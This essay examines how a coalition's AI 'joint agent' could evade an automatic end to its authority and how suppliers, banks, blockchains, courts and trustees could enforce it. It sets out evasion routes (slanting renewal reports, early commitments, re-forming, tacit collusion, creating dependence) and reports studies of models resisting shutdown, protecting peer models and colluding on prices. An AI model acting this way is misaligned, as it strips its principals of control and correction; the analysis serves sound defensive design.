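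For a single joint agent, gradual cuts mainly limit a final spending spree and give suppliers time to find other customers. A fixed date with a winding-down period suits it best, because a random end would burden suppliers to prevent an internal conflict that a single agent doesn't have. Separate agents might add staggered dates. In either case, the ten should decide on renewal before the cuts begin, or a coalition that works well will lose weeks of buying every term. If they decide on day 45, the joint agent can either keep its full powers or use the remaining half of the term to finish its work.

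## Whether a capable joint agent could get round the lapse

A winding-down period assumes that the joint agent lets its term run out. Even if every mechanism works as designed, so that on day 91 the credentials have expired, the treasury is paying out and the gateway is closed, a capable joint agent could get round the lapse without breaking any of them. It could influence the people who decide on renewal, use its authority while it lasts, or arrange for the cooperation to continue in another form.

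### Winning the renewal

The simplest way for a joint agent to outlast its term is to get the term renewed. Renewal relies on each principal's signature reflecting their own informed judgement. But the joint agent may write the account that the ten shopkeepers read before signing. It also answers their questions and knows a lot about their shops, so it is well placed to influence that judgement.

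A threshold magnifies small amounts of influence. If a persuasive report raises each of ten indifferent shopkeepers' chance of signing from 50% to 70%, the coalition's chance of renewal under a seven-of-ten rule rises from 17% to 65%. Under an eight-of-ten rule, it rises from about 5% to 38%.

The joint agent could also become hard to do without, even if it misled no one. Suppose that after a year the shops have closed their own supplier accounts, and opening new ones would take each shop $3,000 worth of work. A shopkeeper who would earn $500 more per term outside the coalition would need six terms, or about a year and a half, to recover the cost of leaving. Many shopkeepers in that position would sensibly sign again.

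The ten shopkeepers can keep the joint agent out of the renewal decision and keep it easy to leave the coalition. They should not make renewal difficult, because a coalition that serves them well should be renewed. An accountant could write the report from the bank's records. Each shop could place a tenth of its orders through its own agent to keep its supplier accounts open. On the renewal form, each shopkeeper could state whether they would join today as a newcomer, since people often continue arrangements they would never start. The joint agent could still influence the decision by favouring purchases that look good by the time of the report but cost more later.

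### Moving money and commitments out early

The treasury contract blocks a payment on day 91 but allows one on day 85. It relies on the joint agent to use its authority only for the current term's purposes. An agent that wanted to keep operating could prepay for two years of computing or sign long supply contracts, and each step might respect the spending limit and the list of approved suppliers. (Kept key shares are a technical version of the same problem, which a new public key solves.)

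A credential can't outlast its parent, but a contract that the joint agent signs with that credential can stay in force after both have lapsed. The agent might lose its authority on day 91 and leave the ten shopkeepers with a warehouse lease that runs for another year.

The ten could therefore apply the earliest-parent rule to commitments too. The gateway would reject any contract whose last delivery or payment falls after the end of the term, unless seven principals sign for it. Spending caps limit how much money can get past this check. With a weekly limit of $40,000 and a report every two weeks, at most $80,000 can leave before a principal can notice. The weakness is that the check depends on information about what each payment is for, which may come from documents that the joint agent helped to write.

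### Forming the coalition again

A lapse doesn't prevent the agents from forming another coalition, so it matters only if starting again requires a new decision by the principals. If AIs can merge as easily as Dai expected, the ten agents could form a new coalition with the same members and purpose a second after midnight. A supplier that correctly refuses late renewals of the old coalition would see the new one as a new customer with valid credentials.

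The agents could also prepare to regroup during the term. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes conditional commitments, in which an agent cooperates only with agents that have made the same commitment. Agents that could verify one another's commitments could promise to regroup, and would not need a shared account or key to do so. Such promises can backfire. If two agents each lock in a demand for 60% of the gains before seeing the other's demand, their demands add up to 120% and they can't make a deal.

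The strongest defence is for each shopkeeper to limit what their own agent can do. If the agent can't join any coalition without its owner's passkey, re-forming the coalition on day 91 takes the same human acts as renewing it on day 80. Returning the treasury to accounts that only the shopkeepers control also helps, because a new coalition then has no money until people pay in again.

Relying parties could also treat any new coalition that includes at least seven of the ten old principals as a late renewal, and ask those principals to confirm it. This check is only a backstop, because replacing four members would defeat it. Nobody needs to stop the ten principals from starting again if they themselves want to.

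### Cooperating with no shared credential

The ten agents might not need a new coalition. Automatic lapse works on the assumption that shared credentials and money hold the members together, but research on AI sellers suggests that agents can sometimes cooperate without either.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could sustain high prices when they saw their rivals' past prices, but moved towards competitive prices when they worked from summaries of their own profits. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals in a business simulation, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI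 Governance* (2026). Collusion is harder for larger groups. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two sellers took about 195 rounds on average to reach lasting collusion, and five sellers never reached it within 1,000 rounds.

Ten agents that had never met would therefore probably struggle, though the evidence on coordination without communication is mixed. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often match or beat people at it but fail when success depends on a sense of numbers or on cultural nuance. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports frequent failures even in very simple games.

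In one of these games, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can use a lamp to signal which it is. Both players gain 10 points if the second player guesses correctly and lose 10 otherwise. They have not agreed on what the lamp means, so the sensible choice is to give up some points to show the animal directly, which guarantees them 5. In one round, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat and GPT-5.2 read it as dog. GPT-5.2 did worse when the researchers told it that its partner was a copy of itself, choosing the safe option about 5% of the time instead of 75%. Pairs of models chose the safe option consistently once the researchers gave both players the same written principles for coordination.

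The tests probably understate how well the members of a lapsed coalition would cooperate, because the players were strangers. Coalition members have had 90 days to develop shared habits, such as which shop buys from which supplier.

Each shopkeeper could remove those habits by restarting their agent from a copy saved before day 1, but the agent would lose everything useful it has learned since. They could also restrict what the agent sees of the other shops' behaviour, which changed the results in Bichler and colleagues' markets. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts measures against human collusion to AI agents. But a shopkeeper who profits from the cooperation has little reason to use any of these measures.

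### Making the end costly for outsiders

A fixed term lets the principals decide whether to renew, on the assumption that the ending mainly affects them. That may stop being true as the coalition grows. Suppose a bakery sells 60% of its bread to the ten shops through the joint agent. A lapse would save the shopkeepers $20,000 but cost the bakery $150,000. The bakery could offer them a $40,000 discount to renew, and both sides would be better off.

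The bakery's offer is proper, and a successful coalition creates this kind of dependence without trying. But a joint agent that wanted to continue would have a reason to create more, for example by concentrating its orders on suppliers that can't easily find other customers. By the deadline, refusing to sign may leave the ten with bankrupt suppliers and angry customers.

The ten have to deal with this dependence early, because on day 89 it is real no matter who caused it. They could cap the coalition's purchases at 20% of any supplier's sales, put the end date in every contract, and let individual shops take over essential orders during the winding-down period. The cap would cost them part of the bulk discount, and they would need sales figures that suppliers may not want to share.

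### Whether capability defeats the design

One view is that the joint agent's intelligence hardly matters. An agent can't forge a signature by being persuasive, and Ciliberto and colleagues' theorem about the Airlock holds for every agent, however clever. A stronger agent can search longer for a proof that a forbidden payment is allowed, but a sound checker won't accept one. On this view, designers should concentrate on making the assumptions behind these guarantees true.

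Others accept the mathematics but doubt that it matters much. They argue that a capable agent would try to influence the ten people, or exploit gaps between the bank's system, the gateway and contract law, rather than attack the signatures. Every route described above does one of these things. A more capable agent would also find these routes easier, because it would be more persuasive, more useful and better at finding gaps.

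The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found while testing unreleased models undermine one of the assumptions behind the first view. A joint agent that runs on a public model is probably less capable than those models, but perhaps not for long. A short term helps, because the key that signs orders has to resist attack for only 90 days and each renewal can switch to a stronger method. The principals' own keys last longer, so the ten could sign every renewal with two unrelated methods, and a forger would have to break both.

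AI also helps defenders. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found. Such work used to be slow, and verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

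The AI that writes a proof doesn't have to be trustworthy. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that the proof checker, itself a small, verified program, rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. The ten could even accept a proof about their gateway from the joint agent, as long as someone else had written the statement to prove. But that statement may cover less than they hope. For example, one of Anthropic's results is that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which doesn't establish that a program does what its owners want.

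Software proofs can help mainly with three of the Airlock theorem's seven assumptions, those about the Airlock's own programs. The other four concern the tools, the records, the written rules and the absence of other routes. If each of the seven had an independent 98% chance of holding for a whole term, all seven would hold with probability 0.98⁷, or about 87%. Making the first three certain would raise this to 0.98⁴, or about 92%. The 98% figure is invented, but the remaining risk would come from the other four assumptions, where a capable agent has the most room to act.

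The first view therefore seems right about the treasury, since well-built limits could protect it from an agent much cleverer than its owners. But the second seems right about the coalition as a whole, because no proof can prevent a renewal if the joint agent convinces seven people to sign it.

### Whether the joint agent would want to continue

A joint agent will use these routes only if something in its goals or training leads it to. According to a long-standing argument, most goals would, because an agent can usually achieve more of whatever it aims at by continuing to run. Agents with very different goals should therefore all tend to avoid shutdown. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

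*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a mathematical version. Training shapes how an agent scores familiar situations but may leave its scores for new ones open. Suppose that in a new situation the agent can shut down, for a single positive score r(stop), or go to a state x that it can keep revisiting, for a score of r(x) each time. Later visits count for less, and all the visits together are worth V × r(x), where V is greater than 1. The agent shuts down only if

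r(stop) ≥ V × r(x).

This requires r(stop) to be larger than r(x). If the two scores are swapped, continuing is worth V × r(stop), which is more than the r(x) for stopping, so the agent continues. If V is 1.5, for example, an agent that scores stopping 5 and x 3 will stop, because 5 is more than 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. After the swap, stopping is worth 3 and continuing 7.5. Every set of scores that favours stopping therefore has a counterpart that favours continuing. With ten states like x, it has ten such counterparts. If training is equally likely to produce any of these sets, the chance that the agent prefers to stop is at most one in eleven.

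The conclusion depends heavily on "equally likely". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this describes trained models poorly because they carry over what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Agents may also have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh the benefits of continuing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to an earlier group of theorems on similar grounds, arguing that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about how the agent will behave.

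Thorstad adds that a request to shut down gives an agent new information, and that an urgent request should make it suspect that continuing would do harm. This reply is weaker for a lapse, which happens without anyone making a request. A joint agent with only five signatures on day 89 could reason that the other five shopkeepers had forgotten to sign and would be glad it kept the business going. The ten shopkeepers can reduce this ambiguity by stating in the agent's instructions that missing signatures mean "stop".

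Designers can also put the end date into the goal. An agent that aims to buy stock cheaply, with no end date, has a reason to seek renewal. If its goal covers only purchases up to day 90, it gains nothing by continuing after that, although it may still spend too freely near the end.

### How current models respond to shutdown

Direct evidence that AI models wish to survive is limited. The 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* covers two studies of self-preservation and rates their evidence as weak but positive. The models may have been playing a role or solving the problem set by the scenario. Neither study examined slow preparation, such as gathering resources long before a shutdown, the behaviour that matters most for early transfers.

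In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, the three most capable of thirteen models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs so that they could finish a list of maths problems. Other researchers later told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. Confusion about the instructions may therefore explain much of the original result.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a way to check each request's signature. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the type of task, and no model complied every time. The table gives the results for command-line tasks, including trials without the signature check and trials with fake requests hidden in the data.

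| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

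A signature check made most of the models much more likely to stop, so the ten should give the joint agent a reliable way to confirm that its term has ended. This isn't enough on its own, because in the recorded sessions with real software developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Models often gave a mundane reason for continuing, which was to finish the task first. A joint agent with $40,000 of stock on the way would have the same reason.

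The members' own agents may also protect the joint agent. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight named models disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model from shutdown. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the models might be copying human loyalty or avoiding what looks like harm to others. Shopkeepers therefore may not be able to rely on their agents to advise them impartially on renewal or to report an overrun.

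### Training agents to be indifferent to how long they run

One approach is to remove the agent's motive for getting round the lapse. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a profitable 90 days to an unprofitable 90 days, but it would have no preference between any 90-day course and any 180-day one, however large the difference in profit. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will make decisions as if it couldn't affect when it gets shut down, which means it has no reason to spend resources on gaining extra time.

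Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a team that includes Thornley, tested a way to train this. A small agent moves around a grid collecting coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times but can't remember which length it chose before. In game i, a coin of value c earns the reward

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a game of this length, and λ is a number below 1, here 0.9.

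Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer games, in which the agent can reach more coins. The other factor penalises repetition. If there are two lengths, an agent that chose the long game in each of the first four rounds gets 0.81 times the normal reward for choosing it again in the fifth, but 1.23 times for choosing the short one. Since the agent can't remember its choices, its best policy is to pick a length at random each time and then collect as much as it can.

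On grids they had never seen, the small agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 both for choosing randomly between lengths and for collecting coins. For the lengths they chose, they collected coins 11% to 18% more effectively than ordinarily trained agents. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about similar games scored 0.96 and 1.0 on the same two measures. In a later test, language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. The training roughly halved the average probability that they did, from 0.62 to 0.30 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for another. These results are promising, but they come from toy problems in which no agent ran a business or had people to persuade.

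Thorstad objects that indifference makes agents less useful. If pressing the button puts a very valuable coin within reach, an ordinary agent will press it, but an indifferent one will only half the time. The loss has no upper limit, because the coin can be worth any amount. This objection is much weaker for a coalition with a fixed term, because the principals decide whether to extend the term and don't want the joint agent to press the button at all.

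Recklessness is a bigger concern. Suppose the joint agent can earn $2,000 this term by cheating a supplier or $1,000 by dealing honestly, and would earn $100,000 next term if the ten renewed. Cheating makes renewal very unlikely, so an ordinary profit-seeking agent would deal honestly. An indifferent agent compares $2,000 with $1,000 if the coalition ends, and $102,000 with $101,000 if it continues. Cheating earns more in both cases, so it cheats. Thornley accepts this as a drawback but points out that people can shut the agent down and retrain it, because it won't resist.

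The method would also need changes before it suited a lapse. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to be indifferent to shutdown, but a joint agent can lose its authority and keep running, so the training would have to make it indifferent to how long its authority lasts as well. Thornley's case that such agents won't resist depends on resistance taking some effort or resources. Moving a server or hiding money does, but making a renewal report slightly too favourable takes almost none. An indifferent agent would have no reason to slant the report but little reason to avoid doing so, so the ten would still want somebody else to write it.

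## Who would enforce the lapse

A joint agent that carries on after day 90, on purpose or by mistake, needs other people to keep dealing with it. Somebody has to check its credentials for their expiry to have any effect, and somebody has to run any gateway meant to block it. The possible enforcers differ in what they can refuse, and some have little reason to refuse anything.

| Enforcer | What it can refuse | What it must know | Why it might bother |
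|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Orders | The end date, and whether the ten renewed | It may not get paid, or may face a fine |
| Bank | Payments | The same, at the moment the money moves | It may have to replace money it sent without authority |
| Cloud host | Computing | Which accounts run the joint agent or its copies | Its contract with the ten, or unpaid bills |
| Blockchain operators | Transactions | Which contracts and wallets belong to the coalition | Usually no reason, since they earn fees by adding transactions |
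| Courts and regulators | Recognition of the coalition's contracts | Proof that the coalition lapsed and carried on | A legal duty, once somebody complains |
| Other AI agents | Messages and deals | The end date | Their principals' instructions |

The cloud host knows the least about the coalition. It sees a customer who pays on time, and it can't tell from the account that the customer is a coalition or when its term ends. The ten can give the host the end date on day 1, but only for accounts they know about.

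A supplier's AI agent can easily check the date on every order. But it may not reliably enforce the lapse, because models in tests have disobeyed instructions in order to protect one another. The supplier would do better to put the check in ordinary software that its agent can't skip.

### When refusing pays

Suppose a supplier would make a profit of G by filling the joint agent's orders after the lapse. Somebody finds out with probability p, and the supplier then pays a fine of F. If it cares only about money, it refuses only if

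p × F > G.

A supplier that gains $50,000 by serving the coalition, with a 3% chance of being detected and fined $1,000,000, faces an expected penalty of $30,000. That is less than the gain, so the supplier keeps serving the coalition even though the fine is 20 times the profit. Any one of the following changes would reverse its decision.

| What changes | Now | The supplier refuses if it is |
|---|---|---|
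| Chance of detection | 3% | above 5% |
| Fine | $1,000,000 | above about $1,670,000 |
| Profit from serving | $50,000 | below $30,000 |
| Reward for refusing | $0 | above $20,000 |
| Chance that the bill goes unpaid | 0% | above 10% |

The last row assumes that the goods cost the supplier $150,000 and sell for $200,000. If the chance of not getting paid is u, the expected profit is

(1 − u) × 50,000 − u × 150,000 = 50,000 − 200,000u,

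which drops below $30,000 once u passes 10%.

Raising the fine often does little to deter suppliers. A supplier that owns only $400,000 can't pay more than that, so its expected penalty is at most $12,000 however large the fine. A fixed fine also deters less as the trade grows. If the gain were $500,000, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50% for the fine to deter the trade.

Detection is probably easier to improve. If every order carries the coalition's credential, the supplier's files show which orders it filled after the coalition lapsed. If there are any, an auditor who checks a random tenth of all the orders has at least a 10% chance of finding one.

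The risk of an unpaid bill is even more useful, because another enforcer controls it. If the bank or the treasury contract reliably stops paying on day 91, suppliers will not want to sell to the coalition, even without the threat of a fine. The law can add to this risk. In many countries a principal has to honour a purchase if the seller reasonably believed that the agent had authority, but an end date in the credential makes that belief hard to defend.

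Many suppliers would refuse anyway, out of honesty or concern for their reputation. But the joint agent may need only one that doesn't. If each of 20 suppliers refuses with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all of them refuse only 12% of the time. Five cloud hosts with the same probability all refuse 59% of the time. The joint agent needs both a supplier and a host, so the lapse holds if all the suppliers or all the hosts refuse, which happens 64% of the time. If a single bank also holds the whole treasury and refuses with probability 0.99, the lapse holds 99.6% of the time, as long as the joint agent has no money elsewhere. Real refusals aren't independent, but enforcers that the joint agent can't replace will still matter most.

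### When many people need the exception

A relying party may also ignore a date for good reasons. Let's Encrypt's early certificates depended on another company, IdenTrust, whose root certificate was due to expire in 2021. A root certificate is the starting point from which a device decides what else to trust. Let's Encrypt had its own root by then, but Android versions before 7.1.1 didn't recognise it. In November 2020, Let's Encrypt (2020) warned that 33.8% of Android devices would eventually start showing errors. These devices made up about 1% to 5% of traffic to large sites. An extension from IdenTrust seemed unlikely, because a company that vouches for another issuer becomes responsible for everything the issuer does.

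Six weeks later, Let's Encrypt had an extension. Aas and Gable (2020), in *Extending Android Device Compatibility for Let's Encrypt Certificates*, explain that IdenTrust agreed to sign a new certificate for Let's Encrypt's root. The certificate would last three years and expire after the IdenTrust root behind it. Under the earliest-parent rule, it should have stopped working when that root expired, but Android is designed to ignore the end dates of root certificates, which the technical standards allow. The arrangement broke no rules, and the two organisations consulted their auditors and the programmes that decide which roots devices should trust.

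Other software treated the same certificates differently. Let's Encrypt's *OpenSSL Client Compatibility Changes for Let’s Encrypt Certificates* warned that older versions of OpenSSL, a common security library, would reject any certificate chain containing a signature from an expired root, even when they could have accepted the site without that certificate. Whether the expiry date was enforced therefore depended on the software checking it.

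Let's Encrypt kept to the second deadline. It announced that it would let the extension expire on 30 September 2024 (Let's Encrypt, 2023). The share of Android devices that trusted its own root had risen from 66% to 93.9%. Dropping the extension would also cut its costs and remove over 40% of the certificate data that a site sends when a visitor connects. In terms of the incentive condition, the gain from making an exception had shrunk until Let's Encrypt was better off enforcing the date.

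The extension was probably the right decision, since refusing it would have cut off millions of people with old phones over a formality. A large coalition's customers could have an equally good case for an extension. If the coalition's lapse would stop food deliveries to a third of a city, honest people will press its bank to accept the expired credential for a while.

### When the operators can change the rules

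A smart contract's deadline depends on the operators whose computers run the contract, not on any supplier's goodwill. In 2016, those operators showed that they could overrule a contract. After the theft from The DAO, Fortune (2016) reported that no authority could simply return the money and that friendly hackers had recovered only part of it. The full remedy was a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that takes effect when operators install new software.

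Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that neither the foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. A community vote would set the default option in Geth, one of the programs that operators ran. A change would soon become impractical, and the fork took place five days after the post. At block 1,920,000, the new software moved The DAO's ether into the contract from which investors claimed their refunds. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that roughly 85% of miners (the operators who then added blocks) were on the new version.

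Some people objected that the fork involved conflicts of interest and betrayed the principle that nobody can rewrite a blockchain. They kept the original chain running as Ethereum Classic, where the transfer never happened. The foundation put its resources behind the new chain, but Buterin (2016) made clear in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that it did not oppose people who ran the old rules.

Operators could do the same to a deadline, either by taking the money of a coalition that refused to end or by removing the end date of one that too many people relied on. They are very unlikely to do either for ten shopkeepers with $1,000,000, so that contract is fairly safe from interference, but operators probably wouldn't rescue it if something went wrong either. They would be more likely to intervene if a coalition held a large share of all ether. If they disagreed about what to do, the chain could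 split in two, and the coalition could lapse on one chain and continue on the other. The company that issues the stablecoins would then largely decide which outcome counted, because it could hardly pay out each dollar on both chains.

Ethereum's "difficulty bomb" is even closer to an automatic lapse, because the developers set the deadline for their own network. At first, miners earned the right to add a block by solving a puzzle. The developers planned to replace mining with a system called proof of stake, in which operators put down deposits instead. In *Ethereum Protocol Update 1*, Tual (2015) announced a mechanism to ensure the switch happened within 16 months. The software would add to the puzzle's difficulty an amount that doubled every 100,000 blocks, or a little over two weeks. Nobody would notice it for about a year. Blocks would then take longer and longer, and a few months later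 the puzzle would be too hard for anyone to solve.

The deadline fell around the end of 2016. *Timeline of all Ethereum forks (2014 to present)* (Nixo) lists six upgrades that pushed the bomb back, and the switch came on 15 September 2022, almost six years late. The last postponement shows how little a built-in clock can bind the people who maintain it. *EIP-5133* (Ethereum Improvement Proposals) had the software calculate the difficulty as if the current block number were 11.4 million lower than the actual one. Its stated purpose was to keep the bomb from degrading the network too early. According to *Ethereum dodges ‘difficulty bomb’ again as ‘Gray Glacier’ update goes live* (Locke, 2022), the bomb would have caused havoc if it had gone off.

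Each delay of the bomb required new software across the whole network, so nobody could postpone it by doing nothing. The bomb may have kept the switch on the agenda, though it is hard to know whether mining would have lasted even longer without it. But the people who could delay the deadline were also the people it would hurt, so they always had a reason to delay it again. That is acceptable when principals renew their own coalition, because the decision belongs to them, but it is a bad arrangement for enforcers, whose job is to enforce the deadline after the principals have stopped renewing.

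### Courts, registers and standards

Courts can do what no program can, such as deciding who owes the supplier $40,000 and ordering a bank to freeze an account. Somebody has to bring them a case first, and a law in the US state of Wyoming shows how this can undermine an automatic ending. The law lets a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, register as a company. (The name comes from the same idea as the 2016 fund, an organisation that runs at least partly on smart contracts.)

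The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* lists events that dissolve a decentralised autonomous organisation, including the end of a fixed period and a full year in which it approves no proposals and takes no actions. The law also requires the organisation to file a statement of intent to dissolve, although the law firm Frost Brown Todd describes the one-year rule as automatic. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Statement of Intent to Dissolve* (2022) is a paper form with a box to tick for a year of inaction. A person authorised by the organisation must sign the form and post it with $60, and even an inactive organisation dissolves only when the office processes it.

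Wyoming's lawmakers saw part of this problem. A staff comment in a draft of the Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022) considers what would happen if the regular process failed, for example because no human remained in control. The draft let anyone with an interest petition the Secretary of State, who would have had 90 days to investigate and respond. The final version, the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022), instead sends them to a court, which must dissolve the organisation if it finds that one of the listed events has happened. The act also added to the list the event that no natural person controls the organisation any longer. The one-year rule remains in the 2026 text in Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-114*.

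If the ten shopkeepers registered under this law for a fixed period of 90 days, any of them could ask a court to dissolve the coalition on day 91. The other rules would help them less. A joint agent that places 20 orders an hour is presumably taking actions even if its principals do nothing, so the required year of inactivity would never begin. The rule about human control looks more suitable for AI, but a single attentive shopkeeper would satisfy it. The 2022 act also requires a DAO's smart contracts to be modifiable. A treasury contract with a deadline nobody can change is the safest kind for a lapse, but it might not qualify.

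Rules specifically for AI agents are newer and still mostly voluntary. On 27 October 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes are high. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and a log it can't alter should record its actions.

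Temporary access is the principle closest to a lapse. Traceable identities and reliable logs would also help, because they raise the chance of detecting a supplier that serves an expired coalition. But the principles are only guidance, so they add nothing to the fine in the incentive condition. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't meet all ten principles. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the public how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. It drew more than 600 responses, and a practical guide with example systems is due.

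Some lawyers and engineers want the end of an agent's authority to take effect legally as well as technically. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that today's protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. Under their proposal, an independent register ties every AI agent to an identified person or company. Contracts written partly as code govern the agent, and software checks its actions against them as it works. The system also includes a power to end the agent's authority, which they call a "legal kill switch".

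This is a form of revocation, since somebody has to use the switch, but the same contract could contain an end date. A supplier that checked the register on day 91 would then learn that the joint agent had no legal authority and that nobody had agreed to pay its bills. Blycha and colleagues also want organisations to admit only registered agents, which would make it harder for a coalition to operate unregistered. As with other registers, though, people can trade without checking it. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system among the plan's limits, and testing it in practice is still an open question.

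### A coalition with few outsiders

All these enforcers are outside the coalition. That would change if the buying group grew to include most of a region's shops and suppliers, along with the bank and the cloud host. An independent bakery would then sell nearly all its bread to members and would lose $5 million by refusing an expired credential. At a 3% chance of detection, it would refuse only if the fine were above about $167 million. The chance of detection would probably fall too, because the members would hold most of the records and would not want to share them.

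If the coalition also runs the gateway and the clocks, its end date is like Ethereum's difficulty bomb, a deadline that the people it would hurt can postpone. The cryptography still works, but everyone who checks an expired credential belongs to the coalition and wants to accept it.

Hu and Fangting reach a similar conclusion about agents on a blockchain that nobody can shut down. Control moves to outside services, since websites can stop listing an agent and data services can refuse to supply it. They compare this to quarantine. An agent that can't pay for its computing freezes, but anyone can revive it, even decades later, by putting money in its wallet. This quarantine works only as long as the outside services belong to someone other than the agents.

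One answer is to appoint an independent enforcer, such as a trustee who runs the gateway and may not join the coalition, trade with it or borrow from it. The principals can fix the trustee's fee in advance and hold back part of it until the gateway has closed on time. The trustee only has to check the date and doesn't have to prove any harm. But the trustee becomes less independent as the coalition grows. If the coalition handles most of a region's banking and computing, the trustee's salary and office systems will depend on it too.

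Rival coalitions would watch for late orders and report them without a fee, because they gain customers when a competitor lapses. They would also have a reason to report lapses that never happened, so a bank should act on the signatures and dates instead of the complaint. Two rivals might do better by ignoring each other's overruns, but larger groups find it harder to collude, so several rivals are probably safer than one. If Dai was right that a society of AIs might merge into a single AI, there might eventually be no rivals.

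Physical control works even against a coalition that accepts its own expired credentials. Whoever can cut the power to a building can stop every program inside it, including those unrelated to the coalition. To stop the whole coalition this way, they must know where all its copies are. Cutting power does little against a blockchain that runs on thousands of independent computers in many countries. Blycha and colleagues also warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. They mention a more precise tool from the chipmaker NVIDIA that can use separate hardware to isolate an agent that tries to leave its confined environment. But an escape attempt triggers the tool, and a joint agent that simply keeps working after day 90 might never make one.

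Rivals are therefore best at noticing when a coalition runs past its end date, and an independent trustee is best at shutting it down on that date. Physical control is too blunt for routine use, but it is the only one of the three that still works when the coalition runs all the software. The people who have that control must still be willing to use it. A hospital that gets its supplies through the coalition will ask them not to, as the owners of old phones might have asked Let's Encrypt.

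None of these is easy to add once a coalition has become indispensable. It is easier at the start, when the principals can adopt a rule that the coalition's bank, cloud host and gateway operator may never become members unless a court waives it. The ten shopkeepers would not have to change anything to follow this rule, because all three are already outsiders.
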